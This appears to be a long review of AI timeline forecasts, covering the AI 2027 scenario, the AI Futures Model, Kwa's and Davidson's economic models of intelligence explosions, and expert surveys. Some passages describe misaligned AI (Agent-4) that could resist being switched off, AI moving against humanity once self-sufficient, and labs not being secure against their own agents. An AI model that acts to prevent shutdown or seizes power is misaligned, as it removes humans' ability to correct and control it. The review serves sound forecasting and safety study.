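AI 2027 therefore places the danger threshold at about the superhuman AI researcher, at least for a company with OpenBrain's precautions. If useful AI means a superhuman coder, OpenBrain goes from useful to dangerous AI in about five months. If a 1.5-fold speed-up in AI research is enough, it takes about a year and a half. OpenBrain gets the good ending only by going back to useful AI below the danger threshold after crossing it, which is possible because Agent-4 can't yet stop people from switching it off.

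In the racing ending, people also lose control well before any attack. In Alexander's summary, misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them, a condition close to Cotra's idea of a self-sufficient AI population. People lose their last realistic chance to change course more than two years before that.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

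In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the calculations behind the story with a single model of AI research. The forecasters say data support only some of its settings and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster chooses settings, runs many simulations with random variation, and adjusts the result for factors the model leaves out.

The model's first stage ends with an automated coder. The original version extended METR's time-horizon trend to the length that a forecaster thought an automated coder would need. It allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the milestone, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward. It also let horizons grow faster than exponentially.

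The newer milestone, the automated coder, is easier to reach than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*. An automated coder has to match the output of the company's human coders working without AI, and may use 5% of the company's computing power. The superhuman coder had to match what the company would produce with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster.

In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, its judgement about experiments. It first takes over from the researchers with the poorest judgement, which adds little, and contributes much more once it is better than most of them. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose judgement matches that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher. This milestone no longer requires 30 times the speed or 30 copies of each researcher either. A superhuman AI researcher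 in the project's recent forecasts is therefore weaker than Agent-4, even though the same term is used for both.

The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI does all the research. One milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, which the forecasters define as being ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one. If the best researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the AI is 9.3 above it. The model assumes that the best researcher gets about 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median one, so the AI would get about 3.7³, or 50 times, as much. That figure extrapolates far beyond the narrow range of ability seen in humans. Another milestone, superintelligence, requires the same lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

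How fast the third stage goes depends on two competing effects. As AI gets better, its research judgement improves, but the remaining ideas become harder to find. If judgement doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before it, assuming that nothing but judgement improves. Lifland's median settings were β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The *AI 2027* calculations had implied a b of about 0.7.

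If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take less than ten months with b = 0.7 and six and a half years with b = 1.2. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, b was below 1, so better judgement alone kept speeding up progress. In 17% of the simulations, b was below 0.7. The model also includes growth in computing power, which can lead to superintelligence even when b is above 1.

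### Why the dates moved back, then forward

With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the most similar version of the old model. About two of those years came from correcting the estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The old model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, progress would stay twice as fast, even though ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated how much partly capable AI helps. The forecasters attributed about a year each to new settings, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need.

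Errors in the model had therefore affected the forecast more than any AI development that year. Lifland had distrusted the old model enough to put his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, when the model's estimate was December 2028. He made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes in the new model.

During 2026 the dates moved the other way. The table shows each forecaster's median date for the automated coder, after personal adjustments. In November the forecasters gave dates for the superhuman AI researcher instead, but a superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder.

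| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None published |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None published |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. They also gave a little weight to the views of researchers inside AI companies who had expected automated research even sooner and still did.

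The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. The medians have also moved both later and earlier. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything moved from about 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 that July and 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. A year later, he and his colleagues each gave such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

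### One setting, twenty-one years

Kwa praised this model's detail in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), but objected that the model has 33 settings and depends too heavily on time horizons. Changing a single setting could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

That setting determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less, that takes 80 months, and if they all take the same time, the horizon never becomes infinite. A few years of noisy measurements can't reliably distinguish these cases. Kokotajlo had already found that assuming a plain exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, moved his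 forecast for the automated coder back five years to 2034.

Kwa's alternative has eight settings and leaves time horizons out. It follows the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, as in Leike's arithmetic for the automated alignment researcher. The fraction rises with effective compute E along an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

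Here H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly further gains in effective compute turn into automation. Going from 50% to 99% takes a 99^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa's range for 1/v was 1.5 to 4.2, so the increase could be from about 1,000-fold to 240 million-fold. He assumed effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026. If that rate held, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

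In the full model, faster research raises the growth rate, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas and slower growth in computing power lower it. The median simulation passes 99% in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even though Kwa assumes that AI never does quite everything and that its judgement never becomes superhuman. This is a strong result for the useful threshold because it doesn't depend on the most speculative parts of the AI Futures Model.

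The simpler model can't be used to estimate how soon superintelligence would follow, because it doesn't treat judgement as a separate skill. Kwa built it in about 15 hours and put little weight on the exact date. He later estimated that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive by mid-2026, which corresponds to f = 0.6. That fits his range for v only if f was above about 0.42 in January. If f was lower, automation has been spreading faster than the top of that range allows.

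### Anchoring on uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project came to agree with part of Kwa's criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date, based on coding uplift and company revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

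Their simple version assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. If today's uplift is u, the doubling time is D, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20, which give a date of May 2028, 21 months after August 2026. Raising U to 32, the value from the full model, adds less than four months. Reducing u, today's uplift, to 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered about the lowest plausible figure, adds almost two years. Both changes are much smaller than the 21 years Kwa found, so uplift is the better anchor if people can measure it.

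The forecasters can't measure this uplift well. The 1.04 is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range found in a METR trial, which probably missed many of the people AI helps most because they were less willing to take part. At the other end, Anthropic's staff reported 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. Those answers imply a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after the forecasters corrected for an unusually strong model. They argued that staff who always exaggerate could still report the trend correctly. But the earlier figure was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent and the later one was an average from a different survey, so part of the rise may come from whom Anthropic asked and how it combined their answers.

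For the revenue anchor, the AI Futures Project found that the leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points its models gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It extended this relationship and guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

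All the methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the settings for each method. The forecasters said they tried not to look at the results before choosing their settings, but admitted they might have been biased towards their existing views.

### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked its specific predictions against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. With data up to July 2026, the figure rose to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

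The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5%, compared with a prediction of 85%. That was about a fifth of the expected 13-point gain. Time horizons grew as fast as one version of the forecasters' old model predicted, but a third slower than in the version they had originally shown, which contained an error.

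Uplift was furthest behind. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, it had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. The blog objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are only loosely related to what AI can do in real work. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction. That is a fair reply about AI's general usefulness, but the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which revenue measures only indirectly.

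The forecasters also checked the story's non-numerical predictions. The story had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had not happened. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the predicted six. In the story, OpenBrain was secure against criminal gangs and its own disgruntled employees by then. The forecasters doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI met that standard, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. If real companies have weaker precautions than OpenBrain, their danger threshold will be lower than in the story.

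Kokotajlo used the grades to make another forecast, in which an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds less than three months after the August update. Lifland and colleagues now attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August simulations had given that less than a 4% chance.

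The result also seemed to put real progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure that had been furthest behind. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the update, explains that the team used its model to reproduce the scenario's trend and found that acceleration reached 1.7 only in about April 2027.

The grades used the forecasters' guesses about uplift, while METR started from how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so the two comparisons are not quite the same. Either the guesses were too low, or METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. The 1.7 figure is also only as reliable as METR's guess about AI's share. If it is right, AI can speed up research as much as *AI 2027* predicted without being a superhuman coder, and the useful threshold would be lower than the superhuman coder level where *AI 2027* put it.

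Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
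| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was already having the effect that METR's estimate implies. The model gave this less than a 4% chance, and the simulations in which it happened had unusual settings. In the typical one, AI matched the median human researcher's judgement by September 2026. The model may therefore be wrong, and the few simulations that matched METR's estimate may have done so for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The date moved later when they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because this implied slower growth since May than in most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November.

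The straight-line forecast is more convincing, since it needs only the recent pace to continue and doesn't rely on AI speeding up research any further. But it still assumes that research judgement has improved along with benchmark scores. Most of the methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent.

All the forecasters nevertheless concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought people should have made many of these changes months earlier instead of waiting for METR to confirm what the companies were saying. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher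 existed by the end of 2028.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The forecasters have changed their estimates of the length of takeoff less than their dates for the automated coder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median time from automated coder to superintelligence was 1.5 years and Lifland's was 2. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's was about 1 year and Lifland's was still about 2. In *AI 2027*, the same step takes most of a year.

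These figures are much shorter than the model's output. With Lifland's settings, the median simulation took about five years. He shortened this because the model omits AI's help with designing and making chips, and because a company with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments. His adjustments raised the chance of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%, but the chance of one within a year only from 26% to 30%. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on the arrival of the automated coder, and expected little evidence about takeoff to appear during 2026.

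In August the forecasters revised the model, which lengthened its predicted takeoff somewhat. The earlier version applied each new algorithm immediately, but a company must train a new AI before the algorithm can improve its AI's capabilities. Halstead also suspected that real research involves delays that no simple model captures. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore set a minimum of six months for the step from automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts. In most of the other simulations, he capped the length of that step, because faster chip production would make a takeoff of five years or more unlikely.

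The November forecasts imply that the later steps could be very quick. If someone gave a 75% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2028 and a 50% chance of AI that outperforms top experts by then, the more capable AI would also arrive before 2028 in two-thirds of the cases where the researcher did. A simple model by Davidson, which the forecasters also consulted, puts superintelligence about a year after November 2026 if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without extra computing power.

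Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they expect that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They want an industry-wide pause before that point, followed by an international agreement. Their dates are therefore also estimates of how long people have to use AI that is already helpful but can't yet replace the researchers who check it. That period is probably little more than a year under the November forecast. Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for such a short period, but warns against any plan that would fail if the decisive events came later.

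## Economic models of how fast AI would cross from useful to dangerous

The AI Futures forecasters had to guess the values of many parameters to date their milestones. Economic models of AI research are usually simpler. They estimate the time between two levels of AI by dividing the gap, often measured in effective compute, by the rate at which AI is improving. That rate is hard to predict because AI that helps with research changes how soon the next AI arrives.

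### A distance of 10,000-fold

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made a detailed estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy of how fast AI would cross from useful to dangerous. His starting point was AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and his end point was AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year. There also had to be enough computing power to replace everyone doing the work.

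These two levels roughly correspond to the useful and danger thresholds. AI at the first level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. That is a high bar for usefulness, since AI could transform alignment research while doing far less than a fifth of the world's cognitive work. Davidson thought AI at the second level could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it tried. But his model can't predict when AI becomes good at deception, so it can't show whether the danger comes earlier.

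His best guess was that AI at the second level would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. The evidence from machine learning and biology was weak, and he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times as much plausible.

With growing human investment and no help from AI, he estimated that effective compute would rise by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A fuller simulation without AI's help gave 12 years, and adding that help cut this to about five. When he varied the assumptions at random, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. The median was lower than five years partly because powerful AI might turn out to be easy to build, in which case the gap would be small and a developer could cross much of it by devoting more of the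 world's chips to a single training run.

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after that. This wouldn't require a sudden jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

Effective compute has since grown much faster than half an order of magnitude a year. At the 13-fold yearly growth that Kwa assumed for the start of 2026, it would increase by four orders of magnitude in about 3.6 years, even without further acceleration.

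### When each doubling pays for the next

AI's help with research matters because it creates a feedback loop. Better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. But each improvement takes more work than the last as the easy ideas run out. If the feedback loop is strong enough to outweigh this, progress keeps accelerating without new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

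Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain the usual model, which comes from the economist Chad Jones. If A is the quality of the software and R is research effort, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises over time only if λ is larger than β.

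The return to research is r = λ/β. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software quality by 2^r, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, meaning that quality more than doubles.

Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes six months and λ is 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, each takes about 11% less time, and ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, take just over three years. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, and ten take more than 12 years. AI still improves itself in the second case, but the extra researchers don't fully make up for ideas getting harder to find.

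With r = 1.2, the formula also gives infinitely good software after about four and a half years. That can't happen, so the formula must fail at some point. Ho and Whitfill object that the formula puts no limit on how much research people or AIs can do in parallel, even though an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Estimates on both sides of the line

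Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers and estimated r at about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. An earlier estimate for computer chess was 0.83. Paper counts are a crude measure because fields borrow from each other. Language models, for instance, use a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers about language leaves out some of the effort behind them.

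*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds a second condition. The simple formula implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best researcher in the field, so the paper separates AI's efficiency at tasks it can already do from the share of research tasks it can do at all. If that share grows too slowly, the tasks that only people can do delay the rest, even as efficiency improves. Growth in the share without gains in efficiency spreads the same chips over more tasks and supplies no extra labour.

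METR's time horizons suggest that the share of research AI can do is growing fast enough. By the paper's estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that AI can't yet do, assuming that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. Efficiency gains are much closer to the minimum the loop requires. Doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the minimum is a factor of two.

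Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations. This figure only reflects how widely the published inputs vary, and is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. So METR's later finding that time horizons are growing faster does little to reduce this uncertainty.

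### Experiments and the supply of chips

AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives this as its main objection to a software explosion. If research effort were the only input, Epoch AI would consider an explosion about as likely as not. But if research needs both labour and experiments, a vast number of AI researchers would soon have to wait for computing power.

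How soon AI would cross from useful to dangerous depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in research. When it is below 1, extra labour can speed up research only up to a limit unless computing power grows too. The table shows the results of a standard economic formula when both inputs start with equal weight and computing power stays fixed.

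| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |

Epoch AI had no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it cited one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that an elasticity this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Of the software fields it compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress, each at around three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far better ideas could replace them.

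Epoch AI also pointed out that people had automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. This argument is weaker now, because METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that more capable AI can speed up research considerably.

Small experiments may also fail to show which ideas are good. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article by a University of Chicago team, reviews past advances and finds that the largest ones took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* adds real-world data as a second bottleneck and rejects the idea of a software explosion altogether. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that methods that work better at larger scale can make an explosion either more or less likely, depending on the rest of the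 model.

Even without a ceiling, the need for experiments could keep r below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and one-third on labour. If the elasticity is exactly 1, only that third of the return comes from labour. Their estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. With Greenblatt's guess of 0.55 for labour's share, it falls only to about 1.04, just enough for an explosion.

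### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using much more computation per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other.

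By this method, the elasticity was about 2.6, well above 1, the value at which the ceiling disappears. Whitfill and Wu then measured experiments by their size relative to the company's biggest training runs. Those runs had grown so much that an experiment of the same relative size became more expensive compared with salaries, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

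The data can't show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on research computation as on training. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it keeps the number of large experiments constant over time.

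Davidson had already given a reason to doubt that second version. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he points out that the world's capacity for experiments close in size to the largest training runs had shrunk over the previous decade, because those runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed. Better software also lets a company run more of the smaller experiments on the same chips.

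He thinks figures from manufacturing understate what AI labour could do. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. They also leave out the effect of having cleverer workers. In one survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

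Davidson therefore thinks an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 is most likely, and expects chips to become a serious constraint only in the later stages of an explosion. That understates their earlier effect, because in the table, with 1,000 times today's labour, research is 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 but only 10 times as fast at 0.83.

In 2025 Davidson tentatively put the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%. He defined it as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, without more hardware. A 100,000-fold increase is about the lower estimate of the total gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Ho and Whitfill estimate that software alone improves about threefold a year, so Davidson's explosion would fit more than ten years of software progress into less than one. If the manufacturing estimate's ceiling of six is right, such an explosion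 couldn't happen, but progress could still be fast enough to shorten the range a great deal.

If a shortage of chips did stall software progress, AI could help make more chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two further feedback loops, one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it expands chip production. Epoch AI agrees that AI could speed up the supply of chips, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably well beyond.

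### Davidson's reassessment in November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led Davidson to separate two claims that people often combine: that AI will soon automate all AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He became much more confident in the first, because AI was already much better at research than he had realised and was improving faster, but only moderately more confident in the second.

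He explained the difference by dividing the loop into three steps. In the first, better models supply more research labour. He now thought this step was much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models had brought a large increase in labour. In the last, research effort produces better models. He thought this step was slightly stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

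Davidson only slightly updated his view of the step in which extra labour raises total research effort. A doubled pace is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.5, which would cap the pace at double. It fits the manufacturing estimate, which implies a ceiling far above what METR observed. Davidson thinks computing power could well become a bottleneck a little later, and he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

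He also argues that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up must conclude that research effort produces more progress than people thought. That follows only if the other inputs grew as expected. Extra computing power for experiments could also explain some of the speed-up.

Automated research would speed up progress even without an explosion. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* works out by how much if the supply of chips keeps growing. Let r now be the return to AI labour alone, and suppose research labour grows at rate c from new chips and at rate g from better software. In a simple version of the feedback loop, g = r(c + g), so g = rc/(1 − r). Without the feedback, software would improve at rate rc, so the loop multiplies the rate of software improvement by 1/(1 − r), which is two when r is 0.5 and five when r is 0.8.

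Davidson's calculator also accounts for the number of researchers growing faster once companies can add them by buying chips instead of hiring people. With his quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software supplies half of all AI progress, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic may already have reached roughly that speedup while people still led most of its research. But the calculator describes a lasting change in the growth rate, and part of Anthropic's acceleration could be a temporary gain from its first large supply of AI labour.

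### What this means for the length of the range

If the danger threshold is at or below full automation of AI research, the range ends before an explosion can begin. Its length then depends on how soon AI can do all the research, the subject of Davidson's strong update. In his 2023 simulations, AI took a median of 4.3 years to go from automating 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research to automating all of them. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, and adding 4.3 years to that date would put full automation in late 2030. It could come later, because leading work under human supervision is a weaker achievement than automating it. It could also come sooner, because Claude's share had been below 1% in February, and the AI Futures forecasters expect AI able to replace a company's researchers by the end of 2027.

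If precautions keep AI under control beyond full automation, the strength of the loop matters much more. Suppose they would work until effective compute had grown another 100,000-fold, the amount in Davidson's definition of an explosion. At Kwa's rate of 13-fold a year, that growth would take about four and a half years. At 2.1 times that pace, it would take just over two years, and in a software explosion, less than one. In Epoch AI's view, chips would limit the pace, and the range could last much longer. Davidson estimated in 2023 that human investment alone would increase effective compute by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once developers could no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. At that rate, 100,000-fold growth would take more than 12 years.

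The distance is just as uncertain. At 13-fold growth a year, the one to eight orders of magnitude that Davidson considered plausible in 2023 would take from 11 months to seven years. Ruling out an explosion wouldn't guarantee enough time for safety work. Davidson expects automated AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, and he doesn't think people could handle that either.

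## Surveys and forecasts: when experts expect each threshold

Surveys ask people when they expect AI to reach a given milestone, whereas economic models calculate how long AI will take to get from one level of capability to another. Survey answers show how much opinion varies and how much it depends on the wording of the question. They can't show how capable AI must be to do decisive work or cause a catastrophe, because the organisers choose the level of capability when they define the milestone. Most surveys also ask about some form of human-level AI, which is neither the useful threshold nor the danger threshold.

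### Every task and every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The survey defined this as the point when machines working without help could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts did not reach 50% until 2116 for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

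These dates should be close together. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Slow adoption by companies and laws that protect jobs therefore shouldn't explain the 69-year gap.

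Earlier questions may explain part of the gap between the dates for occupations and for tasks. The 774 people who answered the question about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

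The gap has also changed too fast to reflect a settled belief. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey the two dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years, which shrank to 69 in about a year. It is hard to see what researchers could have learned in that time about the interval between two nearly identical milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a similar pattern among 352 researchers, who put full automation of labour 122 years away, in about 2138. Nothing in these surveys supports treating the gap as the time between useful and dangerous AI, which would give people about seventy years to use AI safely.

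Other surveys set the level differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that set it at machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That definition is closer to the useful threshold, because an AI could meet it and still be bad at most jobs.

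### A panel that forecasts its own opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run a regular survey since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey as a way to track beliefs about AI month by month. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 1,400 members of the public.

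The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 answers about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A footnote describes AGI more strictly, as AI that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

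The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only 40% (half of 80%). It does not reach 50% until the late 2050s, based on a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065.

The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that AI had met the definition, which could be years after AI meets it if panellists are slow to agree.

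This way of asking had already caused confusion in 2025. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The average expert also saw a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected to presenting these figures as probabilities. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest match. An expert who was almost certain of moderate progress could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording in its report.

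The same critic mentions an earlier survey by the institute in which different wording changed people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000.

### Who gives the answers

Different respondents can also give very different dates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports when 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit on existential risk expected AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Half of their estimates fell between 2031 and 2036. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

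A commenter on that survey thought its forecasts were less spread out than those of AI Impacts because it had replaced "all" with a more practical "90%". Another replied that the main reason was who had been surveyed. The institute's panel gave a much later date even though its definition also uses 90% and leaves out physical work, which supports the second explanation. Part of that difference could still come from asking when the panel would agree. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to work on AI safety, so a survey of safety leaders will tend to give early dates.

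The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports an even earlier median from participants in its 2025 forecasting survey.

| Who answered | What AI must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
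| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals at most non-physical work, in the view of most of the panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of roles in the economy | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project's forecasters, 2025 | Every cognitive task, better than people | 2030 |

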